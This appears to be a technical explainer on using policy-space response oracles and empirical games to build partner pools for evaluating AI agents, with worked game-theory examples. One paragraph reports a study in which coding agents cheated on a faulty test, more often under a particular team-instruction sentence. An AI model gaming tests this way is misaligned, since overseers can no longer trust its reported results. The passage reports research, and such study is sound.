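# Using policy-space response oracles and empirical games to build partner pools for agent evaluation

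## Test partners, empirical games and what coverage means

A partner pool is the fixed set of policies that evaluators make an agent play with or against. A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. A trained neural network, a prompted language model and a short script can each be a policy. Evaluators need pools because an agent that shares a task, a market or a negotiation with others acts partly in response to what they do. Evaluators have to choose the partners and decide how much each one counts towards the final score.

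Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) are a family of algorithms that grow a set of policies by training each new one against a mixture of those already found. Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the framework in 2017, generalising the double oracle method that McMahan, Gordon and Blum had published in 2003. PSRO also keeps an empirical game, a table of payoffs estimated by simulating the policies against one another. An evaluator can reuse both, taking the policies as partners and using the table to weight them. But researchers built these tools to solve games, and a set of policies that is good enough for that may be poor for finding out how an agent behaves.

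### One agent, several scores

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four language models each wrote 75 strategies for this game, with instructions to make 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. A language model turned the strategies into code, and the 75 from each model then played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds. The table gives the percentage of moves on which the strategies meant to be cooperative actually cooperated. Its last two columns average the three before them, one with equal weights and the other with aggressive, cooperative and neutral partners weighted 8:2:2, the mix in one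 of the study's starting populations.

| Author of the strategies | With aggressive partners | With cooperative partners | With neutral partners | Equal weights | Weights 8:2:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.6 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 65.5 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 | 39.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.8 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 76.0 | 52.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 87.6 | 75.3 |

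GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperate about two thirds of the time or about one third, depending on weights that have nothing to do with the strategies. The choice of partners matters even more. The four models' cooperation rates differ by less than one percentage point when all partners are cooperative, but by sixty points when all are aggressive. The sixty-point gap is hard to interpret because each model's strategies met only partners written by the same model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies are mild, cooperating with each other 41% of the time. A low figure in the first column is not a fault, since cooperating with a committed defector earns nothing and defecting earns 1. The pattern also appears outside these four models. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that cooperative strategies from DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperate 37% of the time with aggressive partners and always with cooperative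 ones.

A different agent can behave well with partners that retaliate and badly with partners that don't. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) reports on games of thirty rounds in which a language model with 14 billion parameters chose its moves directly, without being told whom it faced. In one game against a partner that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds, inferred that defection would go unpunished, and defected for the remaining 23. Against tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the model tended to cooperate when it recognised the partner. It failed to recognise tit-for-tat in almost half of the rounds against it, often taking retaliation for its own defections as a sign that the partner always defects. These rates may not carry over to larger models, but an evaluator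 whose pool held only defectors and retaliators would not have seen this model exploit a partner.

The smallest partner pool contains only copies of the agent itself, a setup called self-play. It is easy to run, but it can make an agent look better than it is. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group risks a loss unless its members together contribute enough. Contributions often stayed near the fair share whatever the risk, even when contributing was the worse choice, and some models kept contributing after it could no longer affect the outcome. Such an agent looks cooperative among copies of itself, but it may be contributing out of habit rather than responding to its partners.

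However, partners don't always cause changes in an agent's behavior. In the programming experiments of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 7% of agents working alone cheated on a faulty test, compared with 33% of agents in the first round of teamwork. Teammates were very unlikely to have caused the difference, because the shared record of their work was still empty. The paper traced it to one sentence in the team instructions about which code would pass. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. An evaluator who compares partners therefore has to keep everything else in the prompt the same.

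### Payoffs, best responses and regret

The terms used here for choosing partners and weights come from game theory. A finite game consists of players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of strategies. With two players, the payoffs fit in a table. The table below shows the row player's payoffs in rock-paper-scissors; the column player gets the same numbers with the sign reversed.

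| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player can choose a single strategy or a mixed strategy, which picks at random from several. A profile lists one strategy for each player. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. For example, paper is the best response to rock. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. Rock-paper-scissors has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose each move with probability one third.

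Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. Write $\sigma_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $\sigma_{-i}$ for everyone else's, $u_i$ for the player's expected payoff and $S_i$ for the strategies open to the player. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define player $i$'s regret as

$$\epsilon_i(\sigma)=\max_{s_i\in S_i}\bigl[u_i(s_i,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\bigr],$$

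the most that player could gain by switching while the others stay put. The regret of the whole profile, $\epsilon(\sigma)$, is the largest of the players' regrets; some authors add them up instead. Either way it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the regret is 1, or 2 as a sum.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game: what one player wins the other loses. In two-player games of this kind regret has a second reading. Because the payoffs $u_1(\sigma)$ and $u_2(\sigma)$ cancel, the sum of the two regrets is

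$$\max_{s_1}u_1(s_1,\sigma_2)+\max_{s_2}u_2(\sigma_1,s_2),$$

which is what a best-responding opponent could win from player 2's strategy plus what one could win from player 1's. This is exploitability. A player who always chooses rock loses 1 per round to the best opponent, while the even mixture loses nothing to anybody. As Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, computing such figures exactly takes an exact best response. In large games researchers must make do with the best one they can find, so their estimates are lower bounds.

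At the other extreme lie cooperative games, in which all players receive the same payoff. Most situations in which one would want to test an agent's conduct lie between the extremes and are general-sum games, whose players have interests neither wholly opposed nor necessarily identical. The prisoner's dilemma is one. Another is Bach or Stravinsky, a coordination game in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which:

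| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. Both players going to Bach is an equilibrium, as is both going to Stravinsky. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks their favourite with probability 3/5. They then meet only 48% of the time and expect 1.2 points each, less than either would get in the pure equilibrium they like less. All three equilibria have zero regret, but their outcomes are very different, and a player trained for one does badly with a partner trained for another. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because every equilibrium strategy is equally good against every other. For that reason, Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, accept that distance to equilibrium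 may be a sufficient measure in purely adversarial games, but look for another measure in general-sum games. They also question scores that weight every counterpart equally, since some counterparts are more relevant than others.

### Empirical games

Nobody can write out the payoff table for a negotiation between language models or a year of simulated trading, because there are too many possible policies and no formula gives the payoffs. Empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates payoffs by simulation instead. The analyst chooses a modest number of policies, runs them against one another in every combination, enters the average payoffs in a table, and treats each whole policy as a single strategy in an ordinary game. If something seems to be missing, the analyst adds policies or runs more simulations and solves the game again.

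Wellman and colleagues give a worked example with three bidders in three successive auctions. Each policy bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next item is worth to the bidder. Three bidders choosing among three policies make 27 combinations, but only ten are distinct because the bidders are interchangeable. After 10,000 simulations of each, the estimated payoff when everyone bids 0.3 is 51.5. A lone bidder who switches to 0.5 gets 44.2, and one who switches to 0.7 gets 28.9. Nobody gains by switching, so this profile is an equilibrium of the empirical game. When everyone bids 0.5, each gets 36.8, and a lone bidder who switches to 0.3 gets 36.9. That profile misses being an equilibrium by only 0.1, so a small error in the estimates would make it one.

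In the example, bidding 0.2 might beat bidding 0.3, but the table can't show this because no one simulated a bid of 0.2. An equilibrium of an empirical game is an equilibrium only among the policies included in that game. The full game, which includes every policy the rules allow, may contain a profitable deviation that the analyst never thought of.

The approach grew out of research on automated trading. William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation used simulation to estimate payoffs for bidding strategies in an auction that forms supply chains, then looked for approximate equilibria among them. In the Trading Agent Competition, research groups entered independently written programs in simulated markets, and analysts built empirical games from the entries. One such study helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting. People wrote the strategies in these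 studies. Later researchers generated them with algorithms, first using genetic search and simple reinforcement learning and then, in PSRO, deep reinforcement learning. They then had to work out which policies to add next and how to tell whether a collection was good.

### Three meanings of coverage

Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, ask how well a set of policies covers "the strategically relevant space", and acknowledge that there may be several ways to read that phrase. At least three readings matter for a partner pool.

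The reading they develop is whether the pool contains a solution of the full game, or something close to one. Call this solution coverage. Let $X$ be the pool and $\Delta(X)$ the set of all profiles in which players mix over its members. The minimum-regret constrained profile (MRCP), a notion that Wang and colleagues take from earlier work by Jordan and others, is

$$\bar\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(X)}\epsilon^{\Gamma}(\sigma),$$

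where the superscript $\Gamma$ means that regret counts deviations to any strategy of the full game, inside the pool or not. The players may mix only over the pool, but the deviator may use anything. The regret of the MRCP is then the measure of coverage, and it is zero exactly when the pool contains every policy that some Nash equilibrium of the full game needs.

Adding a policy to the pool can never raise the MRCP's regret, because the minimum is then taken over a larger set of mixtures. Every mixture over the old pool is still available, with probability zero on the new policy, and its regret is the same because the full game hasn't changed. In rock-paper-scissors, the MRCP has regret 1 when the pool contains only rock. Adding paper lowers the regret to 1/3, since the best mixture is then one third rock and two thirds paper, which loses at most 1/3 per round on average to any opponent.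 Adding scissors lowers the regret to zero.

The equilibrium of the empirical game is less reliable. When the pool contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, which still has a regret of 1 in the full game. The equilibrium's regret can even rise as the pool grows. In an example from Jordan and others that Wellman and colleagues reproduce, strategies 1, 2 and 3 score 1, 2 and 3 points whatever the other player does, while strategy 4 scores 4 against itself or strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2 and 8 against strategy 3. An analyst who adds them in numerical order finds equilibria with regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. The MRCP's regret over the same four steps is 3, 3, 3 and 0, because both players can still choose strategy 1 as the pool grows. But the MRCP is hard to compute, since each candidate mixture needs a best response from the full game and there are infinitely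 many mixtures. A common shortcut is to count only deviations to policies that some training run has already produced. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in an earlier version of their paper, warn that this too gives only a lower bound on regret, and that the gap between the bound and the true regret can differ from one method to the next.

A pool can have complete solution coverage and still be nearly useless for testing. In Bach or Stravinsky, if the pool holds one policy for each side and both always choose Bach, the MRCP has zero regret, but the pool can't test whether an agent can adapt to a partner who chooses Stravinsky. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a pool whose only member always defects also has zero regret, because the best response to a constant defector is to defect. GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies would look thoroughly hostile in that pool.

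We can therefore hold the pool to a stricter standard, called response coverage, under which an agent needs every kind of good response to do well with the whole pool. Research on cooperation with unfamiliar partners formalizes this with minimum coverage sets. In Bach or Stravinsky, the pool needs some partners who prefer Bach and some who prefer Stravinsky. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it needs a constant defector, against which the agent should defect, and something like tit-for-tat, with which the agent should cooperate if the game is likely to last long enough.

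Even so, a pool of those two would miss the most informative result of Das and Dube. They used five partners: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays at random, tit-for-tat, and a "grim" partner that cooperates until the other player first defects, then always defects. The best response to the first three is constant defection, and the best response to the other two is steady cooperation. The unconditional cooperator therefore adds no new best response to a pool that already includes the constant defector, but it shows whether an agent will exploit a harmless partner.

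A pool has behavioural coverage when it contains the range of conduct that the agent may meet. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) builds its tests with this aim. It divides the possible strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, makes sure that the scenario supports a variety of both, typical of human cooperation and competition, and places the evaluated agent among background players drawn from them. A payoff table can't show whether the range is wide enough, because that depends on which partners the agent will meet in use. Wang and colleagues mention diversity of payoffs as a further kind of coverage, but it differs from diversity of behaviour. Two negotiators who reach identical deals, one by courtesy and one by threats, count as duplicates in an empirical game even though they treat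 the agent very differently.

Lanctot and colleagues designed PSRO for solution coverage. According to Wellman and colleagues, researchers usually judge it by how quickly it builds an empirical game that contains an approximate equilibrium of the full game. Bighashdel and colleagues say the central problem is to represent the full game well with as few strategies as possible. Lanctot and colleagues feared that a policy trained only against the current equilibrium would fit those opponents too closely, so they proposed training against broader mixtures. Later variants explicitly reward diversity, but the basic method can stop at the first equilibrium it finds. If it starts from constant defection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it may stop at once because no response earns more than defecting, which leaves a pool with no partner an agent could cooperate with.

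## How best-response methods build a pool of partners

### Double oracle

The double oracle method comes from robot planning. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, McMahan, Gordon and Blum considered a robot that must cross a room while an opponent watches through sensors. The robot chooses a path and the opponent chooses where to put the sensors, each without seeing the other's choice. This is a two-player zero-sum game whose payoff table has one row for every path and one column for every sensor placement. The table can be far too large to write down, but for any mixture of placements, a standard shortest-path algorithm quickly finds the robot's best path.

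An oracle is any procedure that returns an exact or approximate best response. Double oracle uses one for each player:

1. Start with one arbitrary strategy for each player.
2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which the players may use only the strategies collected so far. Call player 1's mixture $p$ and player 2's mixture $q$.
3. Search the full game for player 1's best response to $q$, called $r$, and player 2's best response to $p$, called $c$.
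4. If the collection already contains both, stop. Otherwise add them and go back to step 2.

The two best responses also show how far there is to go. Write $u$ for player 1's payoff and $v$ for the value of the game, which is what player 1 can expect when both sides play perfectly. Then

$$u(p,c)\;\le\; v\;\le\; u(r,q).$$

Player 1 guarantees a payoff of at least $u(p,c)$ by playing $p$, because $c$ is the most damaging reply. Against $q$, player 1 can earn at most $u(r,q)$. The gap between these two bounds equals the exploitability of the current mixtures in the full game, so the user can stop once it is small enough. In a finite zero-sum game, the gap eventually reaches zero.

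McMahan and colleagues tried the method on a map of a university hall, where it finished in 14 to 47 rounds. In the 47-round version, the opponent had 328 possible sensor placements. Each round adds at most one to the collection, so at least 280 were never included. The robot's collection also leaves out paths that loop, because they are never best responses. Leaving out strategies saves a lot of work when the aim is to solve the game, but a tester may want some of them back, because an agent in use may well meet a partner who moves in loops.

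### The PSRO algorithm

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, kept this loop and loosened each of its parts. As Bighashdel and colleagues explain, the payoffs may be estimates from simulation, the oracle may be approximate, and the mixture that new policies respond to need not be an equilibrium. The algorithm runs as follows:

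1. Give each player $i$ an initial set of policies $X_i$. Lanctot and colleagues start with a single policy that acts at random.
2. Simulate every combination of policies and enter the average payoffs in a table. This is the empirical game.
3. Apply a meta-strategy solver, which is any rule that turns the table into a mixture $\sigma_i$ over each player's policies.
4. For each player $i$, train a new policy $\pi_i'$. In every training episode, draw the other players' policies from $\sigma_{-i}$, hold them fixed, and update only $\pi_i'$, so that it approaches
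$$\arg\max_{\pi_i} u_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i}).$$
5. Add $\pi_i'$ to $X_i$ and simulate the combinations that are missing from the table.
6. Go back to step 3, until the budget runs out or the new policies no longer gain enough to matter.

Holding the other players fixed in step 4 turns the game into a single-learner problem, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used. Search and evolutionary methods can also serve as oracles, and in *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) a language model writes the new policy as code. The learner doesn't know which opponent it has drawn, but it plays that opponent for a whole episode and can adapt to what it sees. Lanctot and colleagues suspected that this was why their poker policies won more from weak fixed opponents than policies trained by a rival method did. A PSRO pool can therefore contain partners that change their behaviour in response to the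 evaluated agent, even after their training has ended.

The stopping test in step 6 is only as reliable as the oracle, because a profitable response may exist even when training fails to find one.

Best-response methods keep every policy they add to the pool. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, researchers who evolve competing populations had already found in experiments that a trait could look useless, die out, and later turn out to be needed. They responded by keeping archives, including a "Nash memory" that stores the strategies making up an equilibrium of those discovered so far. For an evaluator, the archived pool is the most useful product of the run because it preserves the early policies as well as the final ones.

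### Older methods as special cases

The meta-strategy solver determines which opponents each new policy trains against, and some solvers reproduce older methods. Lanctot and colleagues write each of these as a list of weights, with one for each of the other player's $K$ finished policies, from oldest to newest, and a final one for the policy still in training.

| Method | Weights | The new policy trains against |
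|---|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | $(0,\dots,0,1)$ | the other player's policy as it learns |
| Iterated best response | $(0,\dots,1,0)$ | the newest finished policy |
| Fictitious play | $(1/K,\dots,1/K,0)$ | all finished policies equally |
| Double oracle | Nash equilibrium of the table, then 0 | the equilibrium mixture |

If the players are interchangeable and share one policy, independent learning becomes self-play, in which an agent practises against its current self. Wellman and colleagues note that "self-play" can also mean iterated best response in symmetric games. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. Giving every policy in the pool equal weight reproduces fictitious play, because each policy counts as one past choice.

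In rock-paper-scissors, iterated best response starting from rock adds paper, then scissors, then rock again, and keeps cycling. The newest policy is always easy to beat, but after two rounds the pool contains all three moves used in the equilibrium strategy. A training method that never converges can still produce a good pool if someone saves the policies during training.

### A run in a three-strategy game

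Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between double oracle and fictitious play with a small symmetric zero-sum game. These are the row player's payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
| **2** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

Both players start with strategy 1, and because the game is symmetric, their pools stay identical to each other. The next table shows the two methods step by step. The last column gives what the best response earns against the current weights, which is also each player's regret.

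| Method | Round | Pool | Weights | Best response | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | 1 | 1 | all on 1 | 3 | 3 |
| | 2 | 1, 3 | all on 3 | 2 | 2 |
| | 3 | 1, 3, 2 | all on 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | all on 1 | 3 | 3 |
| | 2 | 1, 3 | 1/2 on 1, 1/2 on 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| | 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 1/3 on 1, 2/3 on 3 | 2 | 1.37 |
| | 4 | 1, 3, 3, 2 | 1/4 on 1, 1/4 on 2, 1/2 on 3 | 2 | 1.03 |

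Double oracle adds strategy 3 because it wins 3 points from strategy 1. In the game with only strategies 1 and 3, strategy 3 does better against both, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on 3. The best response to 3 is strategy 2, which is added next and takes all the weight because it beats both of the others. The run then ends because the best response to 2 is 2 itself.

Fictitious play needs an extra round to find strategy 2, because the best response to an even mixture of 1 and 3 is 3 again. If the analyst discarded the duplicate, the weights would stay at one half each, so the best response would still be 3 and the process would never reach strategy 2. After the fourth round, the method adds strategy 2 every time, and the share of the other two shrinks towards zero.

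In round 2 both methods have the same pool, but the regret is 2 for double oracle and 1.5 for fictitious play. In round 3 the regret for fictitious play falls again, although its pool has gained nothing new. Earlier studies had judged each method by its own weights, and Wang and colleagues use the example to warn against this. Comparing the pools requires applying the same weighting rule to both.

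Double oracle's finished pool has three members, but a test that weights partners by the equilibrium uses only one of them. Suppose an evaluator scores three agents, each of which always plays one of the strategies:

| Agent always plays | Score with equal weights | Score with equilibrium weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.03 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −2 |

Strategy 2 ranks first either way, but the other two swap places. An agent that always plays strategy 1 loses 3 points whenever it meets strategy 3, the largest loss in the game. The equilibrium-weighted score leaves out this loss, which may be right if all opponents will play well but wrong if some will play strategy 3.

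Strategy 2 alone would have solved the game in the first round, but any version of PSRO that starts from strategy 1 and adds only best responses must add strategy 3 first, because 3 is the best response to 1. Even when PSRO could add any of several strategies, the best response to the current weights may be a poor choice. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that for any solver using only the payoff table, there are games in which PSRO either fails or has to collect every strategy. Their method trains several candidates against different mixtures and estimates the MRCP's regret with each one added to the pool. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, together with the best response to the resulting MRCP. This should give better solution coverage with fewer policies, but it doesn't directly widen the range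 of behaviour in the pool.

### Projected replicator dynamics

Lanctot and colleagues moved to broader mixtures because they feared two kinds of overfitting. In games with several players or partly shared interests, the new policy can overfit to one equilibrium out of many. For example, a policy that has only met Bach-goers in Bach or Stravinsky always goes to Bach. In zero-sum games, the new policy gets no practice in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. In round 2 of the double oracle run, for instance, all the weight is on strategy 3, so a learner would never meet strategy 1. This is harmless in a three-by-three table, because strategy 2 beats strategy 1 anyway. But a neural network trained only against strategy 3 might behave arbitrarily in situations that only strategy 1 creates.

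Fictitious play avoids the problem by including everyone, but it takes no account of how well the policies do. As a compromise, Lanctot and colleagues use solvers that favour strong policies while giving every policy some minimum weight. One of these is projected replicator dynamics. Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies spread when they do better than average. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' weights and $A$ player 1's payoff table. The weight on player 1's policy $k$ changes at the rate

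$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=x_k\bigl[(Ay)_k-x^{\top}Ay\bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets is what policy $k$ earns against $y$, and the second is what player 1's whole mixture earns. Player 2's weights follow the same rule with player 2's payoffs. Since the rate is proportional to $x_k$, a policy with zero weight stays at zero, however useful it becomes.

The projection prevents this. After every small step, the solver replaces $x$ with the nearest mixture in which each policy has a weight of at least

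$$\frac{\gamma}{K+1},$$

where $K+1$ is the number of policies and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0$ there is no minimum, and with $\gamma=1$ all weights are equal. In between, the minimum for each policy falls as the pool grows, but the minimums always add up to $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.4$, strategies 1 and 3 in round 2 get weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The best response is still strategy 2, but a learner would now meet strategy 1 in a fifth of its episodes. In the full pool the weights become 0.73 on strategy 2 and 0.13 on each of the others. According to Wellman and colleagues, the minimum also limits how sharply the weights can change between rounds. Without such a limit, a new policy may throw away what the one before it had learned.

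The best value of $\gamma$ depends on the purpose. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, Lanctot and colleagues got closest to equilibrium with $\gamma=0.4$, but won the most against fixed opponents with $\gamma=0.1$. Bighashdel and colleagues describe two later solvers that serve the same purpose as $\gamma$. One blends the equilibrium with equal weights, and the other stops the equilibrium search early, once regret within the table falls below a chosen threshold. None of these rules can put weight on a policy that the pool lacks. If every policy in the pool goes to Bach, the next policy trains only against Bach-goers, even with a minimum weight on each.

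Researchers usually use the same solver to choose training opponents and to report results, though each job could have its own. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code for both jobs, keeping versions that lowered exploitability. The search produced different rules for training and evaluation, but a simplified solver with one rule for both did slightly better on games outside the search. There may therefore be little to gain from separating the two when the aim is low exploitability. An evaluator has a different aim and can weight the finished pool to suit the test, whatever solver built it.

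### From a training run to a test pool

A finished run produces a set of policies for each player, a payoff table and a final mixture. To make a test from these, the evaluator has to decide which policies to keep, how to run them, and whether to combine several runs.

The evaluator can keep every policy, only those with positive weight in the equilibrium, or only the last one trained. In the three-strategy game, the last two options both keep only strategy 2. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium needs all three moves, but the last policy is a single move that any agent can learn to beat. Lanctot and colleagues compared the final mixture with the last policy in laser tag, a game in which two agents with a limited view score points by hitting each other with beams of light. They used a parallel version of PSRO that trains a fixed number of levels at once, and repeated the training with different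 random seeds. When paired with players from different repetitions, the mixtures scored 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% less on three maps than when paired with players from their own repetition. The last policies alone scored 14.7%, 27% and 11.8% less. The mixtures' scores fell by less on two of the three maps, which suggests that the earlier policies had abilities that the last one lacked.

For a test of conduct, the safest choice is to keep every policy and record the agent's behaviour with each one separately. The evaluator can weight those records in any way later, but can't recover the agent's behaviour towards a partner that was left out of the test. The early policies are often weak players, which makes them useful for showing how the agent treats a partner that is easy to exploit.

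Freezing the partners means they stop learning, so every agent faces the same ones. A frozen partner can still respond to the agent, as tit-for-tat does. PSRO already freezes finished policies. Some later versions, however, store all the policies in one shared neural network. Further training could then alter the old partners, so the evaluator has to save a copy of the whole network. A language-model partner needs a fixed model version, prompt and sampling settings.

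The evaluator must also decide how often to draw a partner from the mixture. McMahan and colleagues remark that in their problem it makes no difference, on average, whether the opponent draws one sensor placement for the whole journey or a new one at every step. This holds only because the robot can't observe the sensors. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, an evaluator might use an even mixture of a constant cooperator and a constant defector. If the evaluator draws once per match, the agent can find out which partner it has and respond. Drawing again before every move creates a partner that plays at random, which is not in the pool. PSRO draws once per training episode, and a test that uses its weights should do the same.

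When players have different roles, PSRO builds a separate set of policies for each role. Testing an agent as a buyer then requires the sellers from the run, and vice versa. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests its agents in both roles even though both players have the same task, because they may see different things. With 12 partners, two roles and five episodes per pairing, one evaluation takes 120 episodes.

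One run may find only some of the possible partners. In Bach or Stravinsky, a double oracle run that starts with two Bach-goers ends there, and a second run that starts with two Stravinsky-goers adds the partners the first one missed. Starting from random play also helps, since the row player's best response is then Bach and the column player's is Stravinsky. In larger games, changing only the random seed can change which partners a run finds. When Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in laser tag by independent learning, agents from different seeds scored 34% to 72% less with each other than with their own training partners. The loss was 0.3% in a second game, where agents only collected apples and did not need to coordinate. Combining runs therefore matters most when agents need shared habits to succeed.

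Combining runs takes extra simulation, because policies from different runs have never played each other. If each of two runs has $K$ policies per player, the joint table has $4K^2$ cells, and half of them are empty. Several runs may also find the same policy, which then counts several times if all partners have equal weight. Fictitious play needs repeated policies during training, but they cause the same overcounting in a test, so the evaluator can remove them once training is over.

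If the combined pool is too large to use, the evaluator has to select from it. In *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing cooperation with unfamiliar partners, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose a subset whose best responses differ as much as possible. For each candidate $i$, they record a list of numbers $\theta_i$ that counts how often various events occur when the best response to that candidate plays. They put the products $\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$ in a matrix and favour subsets that give it a large determinant. The determinant is zero if two partners have identical best responses. The toolkit then adds checkpoints, copies of policies saved during training. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination* likewise selects its 12 partners from 24 candidates in one cooking game and from 60 per kitchen layout in another.

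This criterion selects for response coverage, so it can discard partners that matter for conduct, such as an unconditional cooperator in a pool that already has a constant defector. The evaluator can put such partners back by hand. For a third game, about mining, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* uses three ready-made programs as partners: a cooperator, a defector and a mixture of the two.

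Finally, the evaluator has to exclude partners that are closely related to the evaluated agent. If the agent is the last policy of a PSRO run, it learned by playing against the rest of the pool, so a test with the same pool measures how well the training worked and shows little about how the agent plays with unfamiliar partners. Using a new seed removes the direct overlap, but according to the *ZSC-Eval* paper, partners made by the same method as the training partners tend to resemble them. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) therefore reports separate scores for partners from the agent's own training seed and for partners that other algorithms produced. With language models, the evaluator also has to exclude partners built on the same underlying model as the agent, even if their prompts are different.

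Exclusions can make a comparison unfair. If each agent skips only its own relatives, every agent faces a different pool, and one may score higher just because its partners were easier. The evaluator can avoid this by removing every agent's relatives from the pool for all agents, though this makes the pool smaller. If too few partners remain, the evaluator can instead keep the full table of results and compare any two agents only on partners unrelated to both.

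## What the convergence theorems guarantee

The convergence theorem for double oracle guarantees that, in a finite two-player game with exact best responses, the method stops and its final mixtures form a Nash equilibrium of the full game. The rest of the pool depends on the starting policies, how the oracle breaks ties and the path the run takes, so a single run may miss partners that matter. This is a reason to combine several runs and add partners by hand.

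### Why double oracle stops at an equilibrium

Suppose player 1 has $m$ strategies and player 2 has $n$. Each player's pool starts with one strategy, and every round that doesn't end the run adds a new strategy to at least one pool. There can be at most $m+n-2$ such rounds, so the run must end.

Now look at the last round. Let $(p,q)$ be the equilibrium of the small game, and let $r$ be player 1's best response to $q$ in the full game. The run ended because the pool already contained $r$. Nothing in the pool does better against $q$ than $p$ does, since $p$ is player 1's equilibrium strategy there, and nothing in the full game does better against $q$ than $r$. So for every strategy $s$ that player 1 has,

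$$u_1(s,q)\;\le\;u_1(r,q)\;\le\;u_1(p,q).$$

Player 1 therefore can't gain by leaving $p$. The same argument applies to player 2, which makes $(p,q)$ an equilibrium of the full game.

McMahan and colleagues proved the theorem for zero-sum games, using the two bounds on the value of the game. The argument above does not require payoffs to sum to zero, so it also covers general-sum games. In both cases the finished pool has complete solution coverage, because its MRCP has zero regret. The guarantee is weaker when responses are learned. Bighashdel and colleagues state that the process converges given enough rounds, provided that training has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists.

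The stopping rule has two versions. McMahan and colleagues stop when the pools already contain both best responses. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) stop when no best response improves on the current equilibrium. The rules differ when a strategy outside the pool only ties with those inside. The first may add it and continue, while the second leaves it out. Both rules end the run at an equilibrium, but they may give an evaluator different sets of partners.

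PSRO can stop once it has found one equilibrium, so the pool may lack the policies used in others. A strictly dominated strategy, which earns less than some other strategy whatever the opponent does, is never a best response, so it can enter the pool only as a starting policy. One example is a partner that gives up points in every situation just to hurt the agent, and an evaluator may well want to know how the agent treats such a partner.

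### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

The example is a prisoner's dilemma that lasts exactly ten rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and only four allowed strategies. The table gives the row player's total payoff.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
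| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

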